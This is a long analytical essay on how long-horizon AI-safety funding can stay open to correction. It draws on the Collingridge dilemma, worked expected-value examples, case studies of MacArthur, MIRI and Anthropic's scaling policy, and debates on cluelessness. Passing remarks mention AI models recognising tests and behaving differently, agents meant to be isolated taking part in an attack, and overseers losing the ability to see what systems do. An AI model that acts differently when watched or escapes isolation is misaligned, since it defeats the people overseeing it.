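Ngo also asked why people could not notice such a problem and replace the system with a better one. Christiano answered that the world might be changing too fast by then, or the problem might be too hard to solve in time. Things could also look fine to the people in charge even after they had lost the ability to see or change what was happening.

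Evidence from 2026 partly supports both Christiano and Ngo. METR's November tests support Christiano's worry that abilities carry over unevenly, since models that could do a week of programming could not design a useful evaluation. Reinforcement learning has most improved coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. But poor judgement is different from a bad goal, and the gap between abilities may shrink as models improve. In support of Ngo, the fixes that Chen and colleagues' agents found also worked on tests outside the training set, so good behaviour can spread beyond what developers measure. However, those tests also gave results quickly, and the models had no power to gain by passing them.

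Both men treated the question as partly empirical, and researchers could test some of it now. They could train an AI system on the first-year results of old research grants, let it choose among grants from a later period, and compare its choices with what those grants had achieved after twenty years. Good choices would show that the system could plan beyond the period it had trained on, but not that it could pursue a goal nobody had measured, because the researchers would need a twenty-year measure of success to score its choices.

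## How can a long-horizon plan be kept open to correction?

Forecasts, milestones and tests help the foundation's directors only if they can still act on what they learn. By the time they discover that their safety tests miss the most dangerous systems, regulators may have written those tests into law, and dozens of researchers may have built careers on them. So the directors need to ask both how likely each part of the plan is to be right and how easily they could change it.

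### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but at that stage they know too little about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. Today the pollution is well known, but so many other things depend on cars that changing them means changing much else.

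Collingridge thought better prediction would not solve this, so he advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct. With such a decision, people can discover a mistake quickly and inexpensively, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and fixing it takes little time or money. The foundation's one-year training course does fairly well on all these criteria, but a law that requires one particular test could do badly on all of them.

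Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge's other remedies get less attention. He recommended keeping several technical options available and choosing many small units over a few very large ones that need specialised infrastructure. For the foundation, this might mean paying three teams to develop different tests, even if one test looks best at the start.

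Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can estimate how much of it to buy without some ability to predict the future. A planner in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have budgeted for monitoring it. Croy also thinks that less flexibility can be reasonable when time is short, as in the search for an AIDS treatment. He proposes the weaker rule that some of the options under development should be easy to correct. This is better advice for the foundation, which can predict some things and does not know when its deadline will come.

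The dilemma has also proved less severe than Collingridge suggested. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. For example, a new type of engine still emits gases that chemists understand. In civil aviation and nuclear power, where the causes of a disaster are harder to predict, engineers have built in several layers of protection, and a fairly small number of competent organisations share what they learn from minor failures. Regulators have often let a harmful activity grow and brought it under control later. But the article warns that this works only if the damage is not sudden or irreversible, and people fear sudden or irreversible damage from the transition.

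### Small steps and single leaps

Collingridge took much of his outlook from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper contrasted utopian reformers, who try to rebuild the whole of society to match a blueprint, with piecemeal reformers. Piecemeal reformers change one institution at a time, such as unemployment insurance, and look for the most urgent evils to remove.

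Popper preferred piecemeal reform partly because its mistakes do less damage. It also makes learning easier, because the effects of one change are easier to see than the effects of many changes made at once. A utopian reformer also needs a great deal of power to change everything at once, and people are reluctant to complain to anyone that powerful, so the reformer may never hear that the plan is failing.

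One objection is that some changes cannot happen in small steps. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in September 1967, all traffic had to switch at once to avoid head-on collisions. If, as Yudkowsky argues, AI alignment has to succeed on the first critical try, humanity faces a change of this kind.

But even Sweden took many small steps before the switch. Workers put up new road signs in advance and kept them covered until the day, and anyone who found a sign in the wrong place could move it. The foundation can likewise try its tests with one developer before it asks regulators to require them everywhere.

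Small steps do not always keep a plan reversible. A company might hand its AI systems one more decision each month and be able to take back any one. After five years, it may have no staff left who know how to make those decisions. A piecemeal reformer therefore needs to check whether people could still reverse all the steps together.

### What flexibility is worth

Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of being right, and produces a benefit of 10 if it is right and a loss of 10 if it is wrong. The expected value of committing to the plan is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

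A staged version costs more to run and misses some early opportunities, so it gains or loses only 8. But after the first stage the planner gets a signal about whether the plan is right, and can stop at no cost if the signal is bad. If the signal is 70% accurate, there is a 0.6 × 0.7 chance that the plan is right and the planner continues, and a 0.4 × 0.3 chance that the plan is wrong and the planner continues anyway. The staged version is worth

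(0.6 × 0.7 × 8) − (0.4 × 0.3 × 8) = 3.36 − 0.96 = 2.4

which is a little better than committing. If the accuracy is a, the same calculation gives 8 × (a − 0.4). This equals 2 when a is 65%, so staging is worthwhile only if the signal is more accurate than that.

The staged plan can easily lose its advantage. At 70% accuracy, the planner will stop 46% of the time, sometimes by mistake. If stopping reduces the value by 1, because of broken contracts and wasted training, the staged plan is worth only 2.4 − 0.46 = 1.94, and committing is better.

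Flexibility is worth more to people who are less sure of their plan. Karnofsky put his odds of improving the very long run barely above even. For someone with a 51% chance of being right, committing is worth only 0.2, and the staged version does better if its signal is more than 51.5% accurate. Even a poor signal can therefore justify staging if stopping carries no penalty. Someone with a 90% chance of being right should commit, because committing is worth 8 and the staged version with a 70% accurate signal is worth 4.8.

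Croy's objection applies here too, because a planner has to guess how accurate the signal is. The records of three organisations give some idea of how this works in practice.

### The MacArthur Foundation leaves the nuclear field

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charitable funder, supported work on nuclear risk for about four decades. In 2015 it made what it called a "Big Bet" on ending the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium that could be used in weapons, and eliminating existing stocks. Its documents set two interim goals, a more stable system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on the materials by 2030.

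The plan assumed that existing treaties were stable enough to build on, and Donald Trump's election in 2016 put this in doubt. In 2017 the foundation's board endorsed a change of strategy, and more of the money went into protecting the treaties. But *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) found that this was the only major change. The foundation did not significantly adjust its methods, the countries it focused on or the results it expected.

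Gienapp and colleagues worked for ORS Impact, a firm the foundation had hired in 2017 to evaluate the programme. By June 2020 the programme had made 228 grants worth $100.8 million. The evaluators found that the grantees had done much of the short-term work set out in the plan. They had given officials workable policy ideas, kept talks going between hostile governments, and contributed to a few concrete decisions, including the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina. Meanwhile the United States had withdrawn from three major agreements, and the treaty system was considerably weaker than when the programme began. The evaluators saw no "clear line of sight" to the 2025 or 2030 goals.

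The evaluators could not tell why. Politics might have been too hostile, the data too poor to reveal the programme's effects, or the theory of change incomplete. In terms of the milestone formula, the grants had produced a reasonable lift in the early milestones, but nobody knew what those milestones were worth. For example, the number of countries with nuclear weapons had not risen, but the evaluators could not connect this to the grants.

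The MacArthur Foundation decided at the end of 2020 to leave nuclear security, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. It spent a further $30 million on a closing phase. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* attributes the decision to the evaluators' conclusion, saying the foundation saw no way to reach its goals in the time it had set. The decision followed a planned review, as every Big Bet had a time limit and a midpoint assessment, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*.

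Some grantees thought the foundation had drawn the wrong conclusion. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* called it "puzzling" that the board had not changed its goals and moved the money to nuclear work with better prospects. The association had a financial interest, since MacArthur provided $400,000 of its $1.6 million annual budget. But its argument is a good one, because the evaluators had judged one strategy against one timetable, and the foundation warned readers not to treat their report as a verdict on the wider field or the grantees.

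One argument for a clean exit, quoted in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, is that a foundation that never ends programmes cannot change with the times or support a more diverse set of grantees. MacArthur had also appointed a new president in 2019, and it described the evaluation as only one of several inputs to its review, so outsiders cannot tell how much the evidence affected the decision.

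The correction came about four years after the election that undermined the plan. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* credits the closing grants with some successes, such as helping organisations find new money, but notes that the programme ended at a time of heightened global nuclear risk. A funder that stops when its plan looks unlikely to succeed will tend to leave a field just as its problem gets worse.

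### MIRI changes course

MIRI has reversed itself more thoroughly than MacArthur did. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) lists later shifts to building communities concerned with existential risk, to theoretical research in 2013, to more engineering-heavy research in 2017, and to policy and public communication in 2023.

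The first of these reversals may have been the most important, and Yudkowsky made it without feedback from the world. He thought harder about the assumption and saw that it was false. People with post-singularity goals can sometimes correct a plan by argument alone, although they cannot always tell whether a persuasive argument is sound.

Outsiders soon questioned MIRI's move to technical research. MIRI (2014) published a conversation with Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Amodei doubted that developers would need to build safety into every part of an AI system from the lowest level up. Steinhardt was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Luke Muehlhauser, then at MIRI, replied that some lessons about strategy would come only from trying to solve the technical problems. Yudkowsky said he would not trust tests to settle such questions, because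 ten thousand successful runs in simulation are weak evidence about a run in the real world, which is not drawn from the same distribution.

The 2017 research aimed to find a way to build AI that people could align, without relying on the machine-learning methods behind today's systems. Two years later, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He was unsure whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MacArthur's evaluators had faced almost the same three possible explanations a few months earlier.

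Slow progress was the main reason for the change. Soares thought the field had a deadline, so a project that moved too slowly was worth abandoning even if its theory might be right. Researchers who had moved to the countryside during the pandemic also reported faster feedback and more changes of direction. MIRI kept most of this research private, so outsiders had little chance to notice the problem sooner.

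Bourgon says MIRI later moved to policy because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. After ChatGPT appeared, an article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and the leader of the US Senate opened a meeting by asking those present for their probability of doom. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon thought such efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but still more likely to than any other plan he knew of.

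One of his colleagues disagreed in a footnote. They thought research was still MIRI's main strength, and wanted more technical work that regulators and AI companies could use, such as research on safety standards. A commenter on the post predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

The new strategy has brought some encouraging signs. MIRI (2025) reported that a book on the danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had reached number seven on the New York Times non-fiction list. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported that the fundraiser raised $3.4 million, only about 56% of its target but the best result in MIRI's history, and that further donations helped to triple its reserves. MIRI can therefore get attention and money, but we can't tell from these results whether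 an international halt has become more likely or would go well.

Frequent changes of course have a drawback, because each time an organisation changes its strategy, donors lose much of the track record by which they could judge it. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a commenter who seems to speak for MIRI admits that its past is a poor guide to its new plans, since it intends to do things it has never tried.

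### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic tried to decide in advance what would make it change course. In 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training more powerful models if its models became more capable before the safeguards were ready.

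The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft of the model and against its use to help with weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the policy's threshold for requiring them. But this trigger only required extra work, which cost Anthropic far less than a pause would have.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping the company's model training while its rivals raced ahead would not help anyone. Anthropic instead promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks from its models.

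If a careful developer pauses and a careless one takes the lead, the pause could increase the danger. On this view, Anthropic had learned by 2026 that its rivals and governments would not bind themselves in the same way, and it corrected a commitment that had made sense only if they did. A critic can reply that competition was the whole reason for making a pledge. A promise to pause is needed only for times when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and it doesn't constrain the company much if the company can cancel it at those times.

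Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the new policy, welcomed its emphasis on open reporting. But he worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Fixed thresholds don't fully solve the problem, since METR and Anthropic later disagreed about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed one of those that remained.

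After that summer's incidents, Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training, so a company can pause without a pledge that requires it. But these pauses were narrow and followed break-ins, whereas the original pledge was meant to take effect before anything went wrong.

### Triggers, stages and outside judges

Because MacArthur had written down what it expected to happen and when, its evaluators could say that the plan was off course. This is much harder to do for MIRI's private research. But a written prediction does not settle what to do if it fails. MacArthur had dated goals and a scheduled review, but outsiders could still disagree about whether missing the goals meant that the foundation should revise its strategy or leave.

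A trigger fixed in advance links the prediction to an action, such as ending a test's funding if no developer has changed a release because of the test by an agreed date. Anthropic's case suggests that who controls the trigger also matters. The directors could give part of the money to separate trustees, who would release it only if the agreed result had occurred. The trustees would need permission to make exceptions, because some triggers will turn out to be foolish, but they should have to publish their reasons for each one.

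Triggers can also stop good plans. Suppose the foundation reviews a sound project every year, and each review has an independent 10% chance of wrongly finding that it has failed. The chance of at least one false alarm over ten years is 65%. If the foundation stops a project only after two bad reviews in a row, the chance of wrongly stopping a sound one falls to about 8%, but a bad project will run for at least an extra year.

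Staged funding is the simplest way to keep the option of stopping. The Hewlett Foundation began exploring nuclear security in 2008, extended its initiative in 2011 and made its last grants in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). But this flexibility can leave grantees insecure. The Arms Control Association, for example, had to replace a quarter of its income. A researcher who needs a new grant every year will also be tempted to choose work that looks good within a year, much as CFAR's instructors drifted towards whatever pleased their students.

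Outside evaluators did well in the MacArthur case, giving the foundation bad news even though they worked for it. Their main limitation was that they measured progress against the foundation's own theory, and could not say whether spending the money differently would have lowered the risk more. MIRI's visitors raised more basic doubts in 2013, seven years before MIRI gave up on its new foundations for AI. That outcome does not prove the visitors right, because MIRI's approach might have failed for other reasons. An organisation that thinks almost everyone else in its field is mistaken will also find it easy to dismiss such critics, and may sometimes be right to. It would help if both sides agreed beforehand on what result would count against each side's view.

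### Learning from one case or none

Organisations also have to learn from events that happen once or not at all. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, describes two broad ways they do this.

First, an organisation can learn more from each event. It can record in detail how a decision unfolded, not only the result, collect interpretations from people who see the decision differently, and judge it by more than one standard of success. If a developer delays a release because of one of the foundation's tests, the foundation could interview the engineers, managers and sales staff separately, before they settle on a shared story. March, Sproull and Tamuz warned that people can agree on an interpretation that is wrong.

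The other approach is to study events that did not happen. Some are near-histories, which almost happened, as in a near miss. Others are hypothetical histories, in which analysts work out what would have followed if some detail had been different.

MacArthur's programme offers a good example of a near-history, an event that almost happened. In September 2020 its evaluators feared that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, would lapse. The two governments extended it in February 2021, two days before it would have expired and in the same month that MacArthur announced its exit. Judging by the outcome alone, the foundation could have counted the treaty as saved, but by asking how it came so close to lapsing, the foundation might have learned which officials wanted to keep it, whether any had relied on its grantees' work, and what would have happened if the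 American election had gone the other way.

These methods are most useful for understanding how things happen. Someone who studies a single delayed release in depth may discover that the test mattered only because one stubborn engineer refused to sign a form. The foundation could then look for ways to give such engineers more power, but it would not know how common they are. Hypothetical histories are weaker still, because analysts build them from the same assumptions they use to make plans. People who already believe that testing prevents disasters will imagine that a world without tests would have gone badly.

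### Saving the money until more is known

If early decisions are so poorly informed, a donor could wait. The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for this approach, which he calls patient philanthropy. Most people prefer benefits now to benefits later, so they pay a good return to anyone willing to lend or invest. A donor who cares equally about people at all times can earn that return and use it to help more people later. The donor's successors may also know more about how to help.

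At a 5% annual return after inflation, the foundation's $100 million would grow to about $163 million in ten years. But if the transition happens before then, the saved money may come too late to make it safer.

| Chance that the transition comes within ten years | Expected useful money after waiting | How much more effective each dollar must become for waiting to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $147 million | It could even be a third less effective |
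| 50% | $81 million | 1.2 times |
| 80% | $33 million | 3.1 times |

Someone who accepts the Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 could reasonably save a large share of the money, but the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues leave almost no time to wait. The foundation could hedge by investing in AI companies, whose shares may rise most if the transition comes soon, but this would also give it a financial interest in faster progress.

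The table includes only the money a donor loses by waiting. Collingridge thought that options also close with time, and a small field is easier to influence than an established industry. Donors to AI safety in 2015 could help decide which problems the first few dozen researchers worked on, which no amount of money could do today. Waiting also doesn't produce knowledge by itself. Muehlhauser expected MIRI to learn some things only by attempting the research, and MacArthur found out by making grants how little they could do to stabilise the treaties.

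A patient donor therefore has to pay for some early attempts, by the fund itself or by others, and decide what would show that it is time to spend the rest. If the donor waits for proof that the transition is close, there may be no time left to train anyone. The foundation could set an earlier trigger, such as the year AI completes half of the month-long research tasks it attempts, and require trustees to start spending then.

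## Does the lack of feedback count against long-horizon altruism?

A donor who doubts that anyone will know when to spend the foundation's money could give it to the bed-net charity instead. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Plans with post-singularity goals get almost no feedback on whether they work.
2. Without feedback, people's judgement about such plans stays uncalibrated.
3. Uncalibrated judgement should not direct large amounts of money or many careers.
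4. So the money and careers should go where people can check the results.

Step 1 is largely true, since the outcome comes late and only once, and there is nothing to compare it to. Steps 2 and 3 are much easier to dispute.

### The evidence-first case

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, gives a careful version of this argument. It argues against the view that the far-future effects of present actions matter more than anything else about them. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defended that view partly by estimating how many people might one day live. If the expected number is 10²⁴, and $100 spent on bed nets saves 0.025 lives, then $100 that lowers existential risk by 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶ does as much good. The essay calculates that, by this standard, it would be worth spending the entire yearly output of the United States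 to cut the risk by half a trillionth of one per cent.

The essay's author accepts that future people matter and that existential risk deserves attention, but objects to how people decide. Investors who act on clever reasons, such as a reason to expect Indian shares to do well, tend to do worse than those who buy a bit of everything. Similarly, people who act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, with no way to find out whether they were right, may do worse than people who follow humbler rules.

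The essay uses Karnofsky's distinction between sequence thinking and cluster thinking. A sequence thinker makes a best guess at each step of one model and accepts the result. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several angles and lets no single angle dominate. Suppose a donor must choose between funding legal scholars to draft a model treaty on space settlement and funding a programme that gives children in Nigeria drugs to prevent malaria. A sequence thinker might choose the treaty because of a huge estimate of the future lives at stake, however unlikely any government is to read it. A cluster thinker would also consider the scholars' lack of influence and track record, and would probably fund the drugs.

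This caution depends on how the true values of projects in a field are distributed. Suppose they follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone calculates that one project is worth 1,000, using a method whose errors are typically about 1,000. The best estimate of that project's value is then about 1.001, so the calculation should hardly change anyone's mind. But if one project in a hundred is worth 1,000 and the rest are worth 1, even a project chosen at random is worth about 11 on average. Nobody has had enough feedback to know which distribution fits efforts to reduce AI risk.

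The comparison with investing also has a weakness, because altruists have no equivalent of an index fund. An investor who gives up on picking shares can buy one and rely on the judgement of millions of other people. But a donor who chooses bed nets is still deciding not to spend that money on AI risk.

### Where theory replaces trial

Asteroid deflection is a counterexample to step 2. No civilisation has ever saved itself from an asteroid, so nobody has feedback on such rescues. Yet engineers can judge fairly well whether one would work, because astronomers test the laws of orbital motion every night against thousands of harmless objects.

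In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one and posed no danger to Earth. The mission needed to change the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by at least 73 seconds to count as a success, and it shortened that time by about half an hour. Theory had left one large uncertainty, which was how much extra push the asteroid would get from the debris flying off it, and this single test narrowed it a good deal. People therefore don't need feedback on the final outcome if they have a well-tested theory and can rehearse the parts the theory leaves open.

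Even for asteroid deflection, orbital mechanics covers only the physical part of the problem. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* raises the worry that someone might use the same technology to steer an asteroid towards an enemy, and we can't use orbital mechanics to estimate how likely that is. Searching for asteroids is safer, because knowing their orbits doesn't by itself let anyone redirect them. Thorstad (2023) reports in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that Greaves and MacAskill put the expected cost of early searches at fourteen cents per life saved.

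AI risk only partly resembles the asteroid case. Engineers do understand encryption well enough to predict which attacks it will stop. But AI models, unlike asteroids, can sometimes recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. A large asteroid also obeys the same laws as a small one, whereas researchers have no comparable theory of how AI models' behaviour changes as they become more capable. Developers can also fail at the parts they supposedly understand, as in the attack on Hugging Face, which involved agents that were meant to be isolated.

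Step 2 is therefore false as a general rule but close to true for most of the foundation's work.

### Deciding without calibration

Step 3 seems less obvious when we consider the alternative. If the directors decline to spend money on AI risk, they are relying on a judgement that the risk is small or that they can't reduce it, and this judgement is just as uncalibrated.

They also don't need astronomical numbers to make their case. At $5,000 per life, the foundation's $100 million would save 20,000 lives through bed nets. If an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, lowering its probability by 0.00025 percentage points would save as many in expectation. The founders hoped to lower it by one point, 4,000 times as much. They could have overestimated their effect a thousandfold and still have made the better choice, even counting only people now alive.

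The calculation looks much less reassuring once it includes the possibility of harm. Suppose the programme will either lower or raise the risk by one point. If the chance that it helps is 51%, it lowers the risk by 0.02 points in expectation, saving 1.6 million lives. If the chance is 49%, it causes 1.6 million deaths in expectation. To match bed nets, the chance that it helps would have to be about 50.01%.

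No director can tell 49% from 51% on a question like this, so a version of step 3 still holds, namely that large sums should not depend on distinctions too fine for people to judge. This counts against a campaign that could easily speed up the development it is meant to make safe, but hardly at all against a search for asteroids, where the risk of making things worse is slight.

### What feedback is worth

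Suppose a donor must choose one of ten programmes. Their true values follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and the donor picks the one that scores best on some measurement. If the correlation between the measurement and the true value is ρ, the expected value of the pick is

m + 1.54 × ρ × s

The number 1.54 is how far above the mean, in standard deviations, the best of ten random draws lies on average. With s = 1, the results are:

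| Correlation of measurement with true value | Average programme worth 1 | Average programme worth 0 | Average programme worth −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect measurement) | 2.54 | 1.54 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.15 | −0.35 |
| 0 (blind choice) | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

When the average programme does some good, perfect feedback makes the donor's choice about 2.54 times as valuable as a blind one. But in a cause with ten times the stakes, a correlation of only 0.1 would make the choice about 11.5 times as valuable as a blind choice in the original cause.

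A blind choice has an expected value of zero if the average programme is worth nothing, however high the stakes. If the average programme does harm, higher stakes can increase the expected loss. With an average value of −0.5 and a correlation of 0.1, multiplying the stakes by ten raises the expected loss from 0.35 to 3.5.

A little skill could make the donor's pick worthwhile in the middle case. With an average of zero and a correlation of 0.1, the pick is worth 0.15, so it would match the best of ten ordinary programmes if the stakes were about seventeen times higher. But the donor has to know that the correlation is above zero. People who learn from misleading signals can end up with a negative correlation, like the physician who spread typhoid while checking for it. A donor in that position would do better to choose by lottery.

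The table also leaves out any improvement after the choice. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* argues that feedback compounds, because people can drop what fails, improve what works and discover things nobody had thought to look for. If testing lets a charity do 5% more good per dollar each year, it will do about 1.6 times as much good per dollar after ten years and 4.3 times as much after thirty. A programme that can't test its results won't get these gains, so the stakes needed to make up for them grow with time.

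### Cluelessness, unawareness and fading effects

Critics of long-term plans often conflate four different complaints. One is missing feedback, which is a lack of information after acting. The other three would still be problems for someone who had plenty of feedback.

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that nobody has any idea what the long-run results of their actions will be, so a moral theory that judges actions by all their results can't guide anyone. A forum post with the same title as his paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, replies that ordinary judgements of expected value still hold when these long-run stakes are unknown, and that people can know what matters without being able to track it.

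In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves agrees with part of each side. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which child a couple conceives that evening, and so everything that child and its descendants do. These effects don't fade over time or cancel out. Similarly, someone who takes 100 random steps forwards or backwards ends up about 8 steps from the start on average, and after 10,000 steps the average is about 80.

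But for every story in which helping the lady leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her leads to one. The agent can treat the two as equally likely, so they make no difference to the expected value of helping. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

In her complex cases, there are reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of one action would tend to be better, reasons to think that those of the other would, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Her main example is bed nets. Charity evaluators have good data on the deaths that nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and people disagree about whether a larger population is good or bad. Outside money for health care might also lead governments to provide less health care themselves. The arguments on the two sides are not symmetrical,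 so nobody can simply assume that they balance.

Greaves tentatively suggests that in such cases people should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Say the directors consider every figure from 45% to 55% reasonable for the chance that their programme helps. Funding it then looks better than not funding it at 55%, but worse at 45%. On a liberal rule, an action is permissible unless some alternative is better on every figure, so either option is permissible. On a restrictive rule, an action is permissible only if no alternative is better on any figure, so neither option is permissible. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than Greaves believes.

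This kind of cluelessness is also a problem for the conclusion in step 4. People can check only near-term results. Someone who prefers bed nets because their effects are known has to explain why the unknown long-term effects shouldn't count, or accept that bed nets are also a gamble.

An unaware agent has never thought of the consideration that matters most, whereas a clueless agent can list the considerations but doesn't know how to weigh them. Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future. The most valuable thing to promote may have been science, but this person might have tried to spread Christianity by force. Greaves and MacAskill think people can treat unawareness much like ordinary uncertainty, for instance by assigning some probability to "something we haven't thought of". But a planner must also decide whether that something would be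 good or bad on average, and past surprises are a weak guide to surprises after the transition.

The last complaint is that effects fade. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, compares two ways to spend $1 million, which the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* describes as public health work worth 10,000 extra years of healthy life and research to prevent a catastrophic pandemic. The research might change the course of history, but later events could wipe out the difference. Humanity might survive the pandemic and die out in a war, for example. If such an event has a constant yearly rate r, the chance that the difference still exists after t years is e⁻ʳᵗ. In outline, the expected value of the research is

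p × ∫ (vₑ + vₛ × n(st)) × e⁻ʳᵗ dt

Here p is how much the research raises the chance of survival, vₑ is the value of life on Earth, vₛ is the value of settling one star, and n(st) is the number of stars within reach after t years of expansion at speed s. In the integral, the growth of civilisation increases the value of the research, while the fading of its effect reduces it. With expansion at a tenth of the speed of light, the research is the better option if r is below 0.000135. At that threshold, the difference has an even chance of lasting about 5,100 years.

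Tarsney concludes that the long-term option does well for anyone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some reasonable views of the world it wins only because of minuscule chances of an astronomically large future. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, denying that anyone can justifiably expect a present action to have a non-negligible good influence more than a billion years from now. A longtermist could accept this and still care about the next million years.

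A policy's effects may also continue after we lose the ability to predict them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discounts future effects by the chance that the present "epistemic regime", in which past trends are still a useful guide to policy, has ended. If that chance were 2% a year, effects fifty years away would count for about 36% of their full value. The discount reflects our inability to tell what today's policies would do for people in the later world, who matter just as much. The singularity is an obvious candidate for the end of such a regime, so a funder who applied this method strictly would ignore post-singularity goals altogether. But the method assumes that nothing useful is predictable after the regime ends, which is the point in dispute.

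Each of the four problems can occur without the others, at least over a few decades.

| Problem | A case with this problem alone | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feedback | Climbers leave a first-aid kit in a mountain hut and never hear whether anyone used it | A logbook in the hut |
| Cluelessness | Bed nets save children, but reasons conflict about the effects on population and government | Better ways to weigh the reasons |
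| Unawareness | Makers of early refrigerators switched from poisonous gases to CFCs, and nobody had thought of the ozone layer | Watching for unexpected effects |
| Fading effects | A job-training programme in Riverside raised employment, and researchers watched the gains shrink over nine years | Changing something that lasts |

The distinction affects what a funder should do, because more measurement would help the climbers but would not settle the argument about population. The refrigerator makers had excellent feedback on whether their machines poisoned people, but it gave them no reason to check for effects on the atmosphere.

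### Thorstad's arithmetic

Fading is also central to Thorstad's criticism, because preventing one extinction does little good if another soon follows. Nick Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives, assuming that Earth could support 10¹⁶ more people over a billion years. Thorstad objects that humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to produce that many people. Even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long requires a risk below about two in a million per century, whereas many longtermists put the risk this century at 15–20%.

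Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by f and leaves the risk in every later century at r. Surviving this century is worth 1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …, or 1/r centuries, so the expected gain is

f / r centuries

The more dangerous people think the whole future is, the less they should expect to gain by making this century safer. If r is 20%, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point gains five years. If r is 1%, it gains a century, and if r is 0.01%, it gains a hundred centuries.

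Thorstad applied this to a proposal to spend $250 billion on cutting the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its value. One of the original estimates was $18–50 per year of life saved. When he assumed a total risk of 20% per century and counted only the cut in this century's risk, the estimate rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best health charities save a year of life for about $100. He adds that falling birth rates may leave only twenty or thirty billion people yet to be born, even if no catastrophe happens.

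These corrections remove most of the astronomical value, but the foundation still has a case. With a later risk of 20% and ten billion lives per century, the founders' one-point cut would still save an expected 500 million lives, at 20 cents each. The biosecurity programme does so much worse mainly because its planners guessed that each dollar would remove far less risk. The AI founders' guess was roughly 20 to 50 million times as high. Feedback on the outcome could show whether that guess is anywhere near right, but neither programme will get it in time.

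The size of the danger matters too. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the arguments for AI catastrophe would make poverty, health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. If the risk from AI were 0.001%, a programme that cut it by a tenth would do less than half as much good for people alive today as $100 million spent on bed nets.

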